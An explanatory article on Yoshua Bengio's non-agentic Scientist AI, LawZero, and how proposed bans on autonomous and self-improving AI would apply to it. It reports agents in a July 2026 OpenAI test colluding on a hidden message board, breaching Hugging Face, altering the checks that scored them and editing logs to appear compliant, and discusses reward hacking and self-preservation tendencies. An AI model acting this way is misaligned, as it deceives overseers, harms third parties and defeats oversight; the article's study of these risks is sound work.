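# Non-agentic "Scientist AI" as an assistant for alignment research under bans on autonomous and self-improving AI

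## The proposal and the question it raises

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of AI system that would estimate how probable statements are and pursue no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who helped found deep learning, described the idea with twelve co-authors in February 2025. Four months later he launched LawZero, a research nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. No finished system exists yet. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

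Some people want governments to ban AI systems that act on their own or that improve other AI systems, because they think nobody yet knows how to control them. Many of them also want faster progress in research on how to control such systems, but the AI tools that now speed up this research are largely of the kind they would ban. Bengio and his colleagues think that a system that only answers questions could do part of the work instead.

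### Agents, alignment research and calibrated probabilities

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. If a programmer has faulty software, a chatbot explains what is probably wrong and leaves the repair to her, while an agent rewrites the code, runs the tests and tries again until they pass, perhaps for hours and without asking her anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Scientist AI, describes agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. The paper is mainly concerned with generalist agents, which plan and act across almost every task that people can do, and which the leading AI companies are trying to build. A non-agentic system may know just as much, but it has little ability to act and no goals that steer its outputs.

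Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a system can fail to do this. In goal misspecification, the goal as written allows a reading that the developers did not want, much as a law may contain a loophole. In goal misgeneralization, the developers may have specified the goal perfectly, but the system has learned a different one that produces the same behaviour in training and safety tests, so the difference appears only after release. Researchers who study these failures form hypotheses about their causes, design experiments, train and test models, and argue about what the results mean. This work includes both reasoning and practical tasks, and a question-answering system helps with the two to very different degrees.

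A probability is calibrated when it matches how often things turn out to be true. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the statements to which she gives a probability of 70% are true, about 20% of those to which she gives 20% are true, and so on. In symbols, for every value *p*,

P(statement is true | stated probability = *p*) = *p*.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so nobody can check it from one answer. A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing which days will be wet. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gives high probabilities of rain on wet days and low ones on dry days.

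Calibration matters most when people use stated probabilities to set limits. Suppose an operator lets an AI system take any action with a stated risk of serious harm of 1% or less. If actions rated at 1% actually cause such harm 5% of the time, she is accepting five times the risk she chose on those actions, and she can't detect this from the stated risks alone.

### Why agents misbehave, on Bengio's account

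The case for Scientist AI starts from a diagnosis of current systems. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) attributes these behaviors to the two stages in which companies train their most advanced models.

In the first stage, developers train a model to imitate human text. People write in pursuit of goals, so the patterns the model reproduces reflect those goals. Self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing, so a good imitation will include them.

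The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which the developers adjust the network step by step so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. They reward correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, success at tasks in the outside world such as using software tools, and behaviour that human raters approve of or that another AI system predicts they would score highly. The rewards stop when training ends, but the system keeps behaving as if they were still coming.

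Developers can reward only a stand-in for what they want. A program decides whether a task counts as done, or a rater decides whether an answer is good, and both can be wrong. Raters respond to flattery and overlook things. A system that searches for high-scoring behaviour will sometimes find some that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the target. Larger models trained for longer search better, so on this account the problem gets worse as models improve.

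Bengio adds that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining control over the surroundings, help with almost any final goal. A system may therefore behave as if it wanted to survive even though nobody gave it that aim. Cooperation also helps when several agents have overlapping goals. He says that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that nothing in the argument requires AI systems to have experiences.

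Two months before his post, an incident seemed to show much of this at once. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents. *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) reports that 1,206 agents that should have worked in isolation found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages within a week. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and searched private data there as part of a plan to cheat on their tasks. Agents then tried to edit their activity logs to make it look as if they had followed the rules. Hugging Face reported the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*.

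TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of Bengio's post, lists several details he draws from the forensic reports that match his diagnosis. The agents had apparently learned how to alter the files or programs that determined whether they had succeeded, which is a direct form of reward hacking. In their private reasoning, they described the operation as a way to understand the scoring and better hide their actions. Some agents gave up expected reward to help others, as one would expect if developers had rewarded groups of agents for shared results. Bengio thinks companies may already train agents that way, but they have not published the details. He also suggests that a precise goal, such as winning a hacking contest, tends to override vague instructions about good conduct whenever the instructions can be read to allow it.

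Bengio presents these ideas as hypotheses, which seems right. The incident is consistent with the diagnosis but doesn't test it, because nobody has put an equally capable system with different training through the same exercise.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, had already objected to this framing in July, when Bengio first commented on the breach. The Indian Express quotes her as calling talk of what a model "wants" or "chooses" "anthropomorphism at its core". In her view, deceptive behaviour in a test is evidence about the developer's containment and evaluation procedures, and the remedies are mandatory testing before release, mandatory incident reporting, and liability for foreseeable harm. Bengio's September post partly addresses her objection. He writes that his choice of words should not absolve developers of accountability, and he asks for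 effective governance alongside a new training method.

They still disagree about how much to expect from each remedy. If tighter containment and testing would have been enough, there is less need for a new kind of AI, but Bengio doubts that they would have been. He compares correcting one bad behaviour at a time to whack-a-mole, and says flattery, cheating and rule-bending keep returning because they share a cause in the training.

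### LawZero

In 2023, Bengio was the lead signatory of an open letter that asked companies to pause work on powerful AI models for six months, but they did not. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), Bengio then decided that public warnings were not enough, and in the spring of 2024 he began the work that became LawZero.

LawZero launched on 3 June 2025 with a little over 15 researchers, after incubation at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put its initial funding at US$30 million. The donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its stated aim is to develop AI that is "safe by design", meaning that safety comes from how the system works rather than from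 restraints that developers add afterwards. LawZero (2025) said in its launch announcement that it had chosen a nonprofit structure to insulate itself from market and government pressures.

Governments have since become major funders. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, about seven times the sum it started with. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, roughly the same amount, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. In LawZero's (2026) announcement, ministers from both countries spoke of technological sovereignty as well as safety, so the funders also have an interest in a home-grown AI industry. That interest doesn't discredit the research, but it is in tension with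 the reason LawZero gave for being a nonprofit.

LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to reach 100 within a year. Its managers told Patriquin that the immediate goal was a tool that could attach to existing AI models and act as a guardrail against their worst tendencies. They had not decided what would follow, but one possibility was an entirely new model to compete with the commercial ones. LawZero therefore does not expect its first product to be an assistant for alignment researchers.

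### Three uses

The 2025 paper contrasts Scientist AI with systems that learn to reach goals. Its designers would train it to explain the data it has seen and to say how probable each explanation is. (In LawZero's present design the central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true.) Bengio and colleagues foresee three main uses:

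1. **Speeding up science.** Human scientists would use it as a tool, in healthcare among other fields. The paper's claim is that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without having anything like human agency.
2. **Guarding other AI systems.** Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail would block the action if the risk exceeded what people had decided to tolerate.
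3. **Helping to build smarter AIs safely.** Researchers would use it to develop systems more intelligent than any human, a task that the paper calls particularly dangerous to attempt with agents.

Alignment research is a kind of science, and the paper lists AI safety among the fields that Scientist AI could help. Alignment research also overlaps with building smarter AIs, because people who better understand how to train a system to do what they intend can often train a more capable one too.

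Bengio and colleagues present the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents as a pragmatic measure in case society goes ahead with highly capable agents despite the risks. This use presupposes that such agents exist, so there would be much less need for a guardrail under a strict and effective ban on agents.

LawZero's 2025 and 2026 announcements also list overseeing agents and speeding up science as purposes, but where the paper lists building smarter AIs, they list better understanding AI risks and how to avoid them. The difference matters for whether a ban would allow the work. A regulator could readily permit a tool for understanding risks, but a tool for building superintelligent AI is close to what some proposed bans are meant to stop.

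### The dilemma

The events of July helped those who want restrictions. Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that by the end of August OpenAI had slowed its most advanced development work while it improved its safeguards. In October, Bengio wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers at those firms, that "we need to slow down". He objected in particular to the race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. He also wrote that LawZero and groups like it lack time and people.

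Slowing AI development and speeding up alignment research are reasonably compatible goals. A pause is most useful if researchers spend it learning how to control advanced AI, and the faster they learn, the shorter the pause can be. But bans meant to slow development could also prohibit tools that would speed up the research. Alignment research happens largely on computers, and an agent can take a piece of it from a rough idea to a result by writing the training code, running the experiment and reading the output. An autonomy ban would prohibit AI systems that plan and act without continuing human direction. A self-improvement ban would prohibit AI systems that improve themselves or that build or improve other AI systems. An agent left alone to run alignment experiments would probably fall under the autonomy ban, and it might also fall under the self-improvement ban if its experiments involved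 training a model to be more honest.

If supporters of the bans won an exemption for alignment research, it would allow most of what the bans are meant to prevent, because the code that trains a safer model looks much like the code that trains a stronger one, and an agent that can write one can generally write the other. The agent's results would also be hard to trust. If Bengio's diagnosis is right, an agent whose developers rewarded it for approval has learned to produce results that look convincing to the people who check them, and in alignment research those people often have no independent way to tell whether a result is correct. Without an exemption, researchers can still trust whoever did the work, but they lose the speed that agents would provide.

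Bengio proposes Scientist AI as a way to resolve this dilemma. A researcher would ask it how probable a hypothesis is, or which of several experiments would tell her most, and she or her colleagues would then act on the answer. No AI would need to plan or act on its own. Whether this resolves the dilemma depends on whether the system is useful enough when people must still write the code and run the experiments, and on whether it is permitted. A ban on AI that improves AI might also cover a system whose answers help people build the next AI system.

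## What bans on autonomous and self-improving AI would forbid

People who want to ban dangerous AI systems disagree about what makes a system dangerous. Some would forbid systems that act without human direction. Others would forbid AI from helping to make other AI, or would limit what a system can do or how much computation developers may use to train it. A system that only answers questions, such as Scientist AI, might be legal under one of these bans and illegal under another.

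None of the main proposals is law. One is written as a treaty, and the rest are a scientists' statement, essays and policy plans.

### The main proposals

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They agreed on five red lines for AI development and published them in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research group FAR.AI. Only the scientists' own group, which can't make law, adopted the statement, though a database of AI policy documents labels it "enacted". In its later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, IDAIS asked that developers show national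 authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than people, for at least 20 years. ControlAI says in *The Direct Institutional Plan* that it has also drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

Two proposals from early 2025 focus on autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) opposes building fully autonomous agents on ethical and safety grounds. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Aguirre describes as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most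 capable people. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, one of LawZero's first donors.

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. It sets out a full treaty, article by article, to be led by the United States and China. The researchers write that the political will for it does not yet exist and that their numbers are best guesses.

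The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a milder policy it calls "pacing". Pacing would let companies automate AI research until they crossed certain risk thresholds, and would then give them incentives to move resources elsewhere.

The table sorts the proposals by what would trigger a restriction. "Binding draft" means wording that would bind governments if they adopted it.

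| Text | Status | Acting without human direction | AI's part in making AI | Capability | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Statement | Autonomous cyberattacks | Copying or improving itself, or creating equally able systems, without human approval and help | Substantial help with weapons of mass destruction; deceiving regulators | Registration above thresholds |
| *A Narrow Path* | Proposal | No separate rule | Any AI improving another AI, if the rule covers that kind of AI | Superhuman general ability; ability to escape | Oversight of large data centres |
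| Mitchell and colleagues | Proposal | Writing and running its own code beyond set limits | None | None | None |
| Aguirre | Proposal | High autonomy, if combined with generality and intelligence | No separate rule | Generality and intelligence, if combined with autonomy | Hard caps |
| Scher and colleagues | Binding draft | No separate rule | Research that advances towards superintelligence, whoever does it | Superintelligence | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval above 10²² |
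| IFP | Proposal | None | Automated AI research that poses severe risks | Risk thresholds for research activities | None |

### Acting without human direction

Mitchell and colleagues sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the output decides which of two human-written paths the program takes, as in a guardrail. At the third, the model chooses a tool and its settings, and at the fourth it also decides what to do next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

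The authors oppose developing systems at the fifth level, which they call fully autonomous. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, although how safe these are depends on the task and on what the people actually do.

Their definition is hard to apply because it doesn't match their list of levels. In the text, Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Their list puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, without mentioning constraints. An agent that writes and runs experiments inside a sealed computer, with no internet access and a fixed budget, is therefore fully autonomous under the list but not under the definition, as long as the isolation holds. A regulator would have to choose between the two. The July breach is a reason to be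 careful with the definition, since OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be working in isolation.

Aguirre defines autonomy more broadly, as "independence of action", and his concern is with autonomous systems that are also general and highly intelligent, not with autonomy by itself. The essay's website, Keep The Future Human, says that systems with high levels of all three "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". It gives a bot that bids in auctions by itself as one of the least worrying examples, because the bot can do little else. Aguirre would therefore accept some systems that act entirely alone. He would also accept a very knowledgeable system with little autonomy, as long as people could control it well enough for its level of ability.

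The IDAIS statement uses the word "autonomously", without defining it, in its red line on cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Another red line forbids actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence. This assumes the system can act, but doesn't specify how much influence is too much.

### AI that improves AI

The IDAIS scientists' red line on self-improvement covers more than a system editing its own code. They say no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and they extend this to creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities. A model that trained its own successor would therefore cross the line even if it never changed itself, but one that trained a much weaker program to filter spam would not.

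They don't say what counts as an improvement. An agent that retrained itself to be more honest, without gaining new skills, would be better in the sense that matters most to alignment researchers. The comparison of abilities applies to new systems, so it wouldn't obviously exempt this case. On a plain reading, the agent would need human approval and assistance, just as it would to make itself more powerful.

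ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, goes further. One of its safety conditions is that no AI should improve other AIs, even unrelated ones. When the authors posted the plan on an online forum, one reader replied that this condition would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to help. The authors answered that they had limited it to "found systems", AI systems that developers find by mathematical optimization rather than write by hand. They said this excluded most harmless software and covered only a very small subset of AI activities.

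The definition would cover nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, because developers produce the internal numbers of every modern neural network by optimization. The rule would restrict what people could do with ChatGPT but wouldn't ban it, and the restrictions would mainly affect programmers who use it to build other AI systems. The exemption would do little for alignment researchers, since nearly all the tools they most want are found systems. Scientist AI's Predictor would also be a found system, although the ordinary code around it would not.

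The condition's wording also leaves unclear who improves an AI when a person acts on another AI's advice. If a chatbot suggests a better setting for a training run and a programmer types it in, either the chatbot or the programmer could be said to have improved the AI being trained. The distinction hardly matters under the IDAIS red line, because the programmer both approved the change and helped to make it. Under a rule against AIs improving AIs, it could determine whether the law allows an AI research assistant at all.

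Under the narrower definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, self-improvement is recursive only if it makes a system meaningfully more capable and the gains compound. One suggestion from a chatbot wouldn't qualify, and neither would a single round of self-training that led to no further improvement. A ban that used this definition would allow much more research than the IDAIS red line, but regulators might have trouble recognizing a self-improvement loop until it had already started.

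Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting certain research regardless of who does it. Their draft covers new training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed to build it. It also covers ways of training AI outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Even a person working alone without a computer could break these rules. Governments would have to prevent the banned part of this research, and they could not fund, teach or publish it, or provide controlled tools for it.

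They want to stop development before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. Once such AI exists, governments would have to police how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which is much harder to check. They concentrated on training because they judged in August 2025, more than a year ago, that existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing substantially to the creation of superintelligence.

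IFP does not treat automated AI research as wrong in itself. Under its plan, someone would first have to specify which automated activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what point they become that risky. Companies that passed this threshold would have reasons to use their computing power and staff to spread existing AI or to make further automation safer.

### Whether human approval is enough

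One example illustrates the differences. An agent proposes a new method for training AI models. A researcher reads and approves the proposal, and the agent then writes the code and trains a new model as capable as itself.

The IDAIS scientists require both human approval and assistance, so her signature alone does not seem to be enough. If she also checked the code and started the training, she would probably have assisted, but the statement sets no minimum amount of assistance. Her approval would apparently make no difference under the condition in *A Narrow Path*, since an AI would still be improving AI. For Mitchell and colleagues, the answer would depend on how much control she had while the agent was running its own code.

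Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, the researcher's approval would not count, but government inspectors' approval might. A training run of more than 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. It could also use only techniques on an official list, which would not include new methods. Smaller runs would not need approval, but the research behind them could still be illegal.

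Researchers who study autonomy also doubt that requiring human approval is enough to keep an agent from being autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role. From the least autonomous agent to the most, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. An agent that needs approval for its actions is therefore at the second-highest of five levels. It may do nearly all the planning and work, and the user may see only the points where it stops for permission.

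The scale from Feng and colleagues shows what a ban might miss. If a law counted an agent as supervised whenever somebody clicked "approve", companies could comply even if people understood very little of what the agents were doing. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI, so a law would have to require a human approver.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. Developers could run the same model as a closely supervised assistant in one product and as a nearly independent agent in another, so a ban on autonomy could regulate the product without regulating the model. The IDAIS red line on self-improvement would be harder to satisfy by changing the product, because it concerns what a system is able to do, and selling a model as an assistant doesn't remove its abilities.

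### What a system can do

Some restrictions would apply even to a system that never acts. Under the IDAIS red line on weapons, AI should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. A chatbot could cross this line by answering questions well. Another red line prohibits systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines. The scientists would require developers to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems do not cross the red lines.

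*A Narrow Path* would cap general intelligence below the superhuman level and forbid systems capable of breaking out of their environment. The cap would apply whether or not a system has goals, so Scientist AI might exceed it by becoming better than people at answering questions in every field, even if it could do nothing but answer. Aguirre's rule would be more lenient because its criteria also include high autonomy.

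Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI whose thinking is so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for this ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict training according to what the finished system can do, but they say no one can confidently predict this before training it.

They therefore add a legal presumption. If a developer breaks the draft's limits on AI training without authorization, governments will assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. The developer could not rebut this by showing that it meant to build something harmless. The draft also defines AI broadly to include systems that perform tasks requiring cognition, so a system that only answers questions would count. The drafters admit that this definition may be too broad, and they don't want it to cover spellcheckers.

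### How much computation training used

Limits on computation are easier to write down. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are basic arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Scher and colleagues would set three limits:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to modify a model that already existed when the agreement began.
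- Anyone who wanted to use more than 10²² FLOP would have to hand over the training code and give officials supervised access to the data, as well as obtain the inspectors' approval.

The lowest limit is roughly what a small company could reach with a week's work on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the authors' figures, each chip performs up to 990 × 10¹² operations a second, so

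16 × 990 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about seven days.

The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would monitor any larger cluster, so a developer couldn't get there much faster without being noticed.

The ban would have caught many models that already existed. The authors estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. They chose a low figure partly because developers keep finding more efficient methods. On past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after *t* years produce a model as good as one that takes

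10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP

today. After two years that is 9 × 10²⁴, well above DeepSeek-V3. A fixed limit would therefore get weaker every year unless governments also slowed research into better methods, which is the authors' main reason for restricting research at all. Their historical example is the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, which by one estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step.

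In an appendix on Keep The Future Human, Aguirre gives an example with a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. He would also limit the speed of a finished model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s. In his example, the US government would ask companies to stop larger training runs and then introduce licences. Keep The Future Human also describes chips that could help enforce the limits by running a model only for a licensed amount of computation before needing new permission. A regulator could then switch the model off by withholding that permission.

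These limits apply whether or not a system is an agent. If LawZero trained a large new model of its own, as its managers have considered doing, inspectors would count the training operations as they would for anyone else. The limits also apply to training for safety. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters, which includes retraining a model to be more honest.

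### Exemptions for tools and safety research

Aguirre's proposal is the most permissive towards tools. He wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable but does not combine high autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence. He expects it to speed up science and help people govern more powerful AI. Developers of systems that do combine all three traits would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Safe harbours would exempt developers of more limited and controllable systems from this liability. Aguirre doesn't present the exemption as permission to exceed the computation caps.

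Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. They list "scientific discovery" among the research they would leave unrestricted. An international technical body could grant exceptions to the training limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe. The United States or China could veto these exceptions.

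Neither list includes alignment research. Much of it would remain legal, because the draft restricts only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Methods that make a model both more obedient and better at general tasks could fall under the restriction. The draft makes some experiments easier by excluding prompting from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters.

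Scher and colleagues discuss whether AI could do the alignment research itself, which would allow a much shorter pause, but they call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that AGIs capable enough to solve it would be more dangerous to create. They also doubt that early AGIs would be aligned, or that people could get useful work out of misaligned ones. The first reason applies to any AI assistant, but the second is weaker against a system without goals, if anyone can build one. Scher and colleagues still need alignment research to succeed, since one of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is an alignment field with years of demonstrated success.

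*A Narrow Path* leaves most of this work until after governments have stopped dangerous development and built international institutions to keep it stopped. Its third phase includes a science of measuring intelligence, as well as engineering that is "safe by design", the phrase LawZero uses for its own aim. The IDAIS scientists want safety work immediately, and ask developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. They also call for investment in automated testing of AI models "with appropriate human oversight", so they evidently expect AI or other software to help enforce the red lines.

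Any exemption in the MIRI draft could change at short notice, so a laboratory could lose permission for an experiment halfway through. Officials would divide restricted research into a controlled part, which governments would monitor, and a banned part. The director of the technical body could redraw the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting seemed to pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

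## What it means for an AI system to be non-agentic

A ban on autonomous AI would allow Scientist AI only if it is not an agent. Most people would call a self-driving car an agent and a pocket calculator a tool, but many AI systems fall in between, such as a chess program that rates positions but never chooses a move. LawZero bases its claim that Scientist AI would be non-agentic on an analysis of what makes something an agent. That analysis supports the claim better for the Predictor, which only returns probabilities, than for the products people might build around it.

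### Intelligence, affordances and goals

Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that agency rests on three things: intelligence, which is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it; affordances, which are the actions open to a system and so the changes it can make in the world; and goal-directedness, which is a tendency to favour some outcomes over others. All three come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents.

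Bengio and colleagues illustrate intelligence without affordances with the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who can think but cannot move. Many people with the syndrome can still move their eyes, however, and even an affordance that small can be enough to act on the world with someone's help. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking to an assistant, who wrote down the letters. An AI system that only displays answers also depends on people to act for it, and Bengio and colleagues accept that even a system sealed inside a computer can affect the world through its operators.

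Scientist AI's designers argue that a system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to be dangerous in the ways they fear, so removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A self-driving car, for example, has a goal and can act on it, but it knows little about anything except driving. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and restrict both goals and the ability to act. LawZero's *Research* page compares it to an ideal scientist who has absorbed the laws of nature but has no preference about how events turn out. One restriction should be enough in theory, but the designers chose two because agency is a matter of degree and either restriction might be incomplete.

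A system's lack of goals and its small affordances, meaning its limited freedom to act, can fail together. Bengio and colleagues call the affordances small partly because the system can't choose its output, since each question has one correct probability given the data and the starting beliefs. In practice, training will only get close to that probability. If the remaining errors followed a pattern that served some goal, that single flaw would give the system both a goal and the freedom to pursue it. Even then, the system could only return a number, and could not send an email or run a program.

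### Beliefs without preferences

Economists and computer scientists have an older, formal definition of a rational agent, which Bengio and colleagues take as their starting point. A rational agent behaves as though it had beliefs about what its actions would lead to and preferences about the results. It chooses the action *a* with the largest value of

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*), the utility, is a number for how strongly the agent prefers that outcome.

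The Predictor would have the beliefs, P, but no preferences, U, and would not choose an action. If every outcome had the same utility *c*, the sum would equal *c* for every action, because the probabilities add up to 1, so there would be no reason to pick one action over another. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal.

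The Scientist AI proposal uses a strict definition of goal-directedness. A program that learns to give accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but one whose training puts twice as much weight on one category has a preference. Suppose that 30% of scans of a certain kind show a tumour. With the usual logarithmic penalty for errors, the first program would learn to answer 30%. If the training doubled the weight on tumours, the second would learn to answer 2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3), or about 46%. This preference is a very weak sort of goal, because it shifts the program's answers in one direction but gives it no reason to bring about more or fewer tumours.

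The formal definition is also weak because an observer can describe almost anything as though it had preferences, even a stone that rolls downhill as if it preferred low places. A commenter on the online forum where Bengio and colleagues announced their paper raised a more useful test. The commenter pointed out that a powerful agent selects its outputs to cause certain outcomes, so its outputs have to change when people change how they respond. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, should select its answers for their truth, whatever people do with them.

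Suppose engineers ask how likely a bridge is to fail this year, and they will close it if the answer is above 5%. The honest answer is 7%. A system that favours keeping the bridge open might answer 4%. If the engineers raised their limit to 10%, it could answer 7% without causing a closure, so its answer depends on their rule. An honest Predictor would answer 7% under either limit.

The test needs an exception for predictions that affect whether they come true. For example, if customers will withdraw their money when they hear that a bank is likely to fail, an honest forecast depends on who will hear it. The commenter set this case aside.

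### Predicting an agent, being one and being part of one

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base their argument on the distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events. A detective, for example, may predict accurately where a burglar will strike next without wanting to steal anything. An honest Predictor would need to understand lying and scheming to forecast the behaviour of people and AI systems that lie and scheme.

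The distinction between prediction and behaviour is easy to miss in today's language models, because the same text can be both. If a model predicts what a swindler would write next and the program sends that text to a customer, the customer receives a fraudulent message. A Predictor would instead describe the swindler's behaviour without imitating it, in a statement such as "there is an 87% chance that this person will lie".

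A non-agentic system can also be part of an agent. A thermometer has no goal, but a thermostat connects that same thermometer, unchanged, to a heater and a target temperature. The thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and responds when somebody opens a window.

One reader of the 2025 forum post argued that an AI system is an agent if people plan to act on its advice in any way. Another replied that it depends on how developers train the system. The thermometer example suggests that they were partly talking about different things. Training largely determines whether the Predictor itself has goals, and use determines whether it is part of a larger system that has goals.

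The commenter who stressed training described a range of cases. At one extreme, a system makes many decisions a second for years and is scored on a company's share price. Any competent system trained this way would almost certainly be a powerful agent. At the other extreme, developers score a system's answers directly and immediately, regardless of what the answers cause. Today's chatbots fall in between, because their training rewards results but over shorter periods and with less contact with the outside world. The commenter granted that direct scoring could produce an agent by accident, but saw no reason to think this as likely as at the other extreme.

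The 2026 paper uses the term "implicit agency" for goals that arise this way, without designers specifying them. Designers may be unable to find these goals in the system's stated outputs. Agency is explicit when people write the goal and the rule for choosing actions into ordinary code, as a programmer might for a thermostat.

### Chess positions, text and routes

Three familiar kinds of program show how far these distinctions go.

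A chess program usually contains a part that evaluates positions. It might estimate that White has a 70% chance of winning from a given position. This part isn't trying to make White win, since someone playing Black could use the same estimate to avoid the position. If another part of the program uses these estimates to choose the best legal move, the whole program tries to win. Bengio and colleagues class a chess-playing AI as goal-directed for this reason.

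A commenter on the forum post challenged Bengio and colleagues with a chess example. Developers could train a model only to classify moves by quality, the commenter argued, and it would become an agent as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves", even though nothing inside the model had changed. The example works because "quality" already means usefulness for winning, so the goal is part of what the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues themselves note that a neural network can propose a good move instantly, with the planning implicit in what it has learned. A model that only evaluates positions leaves the choice of move to code that people can read.

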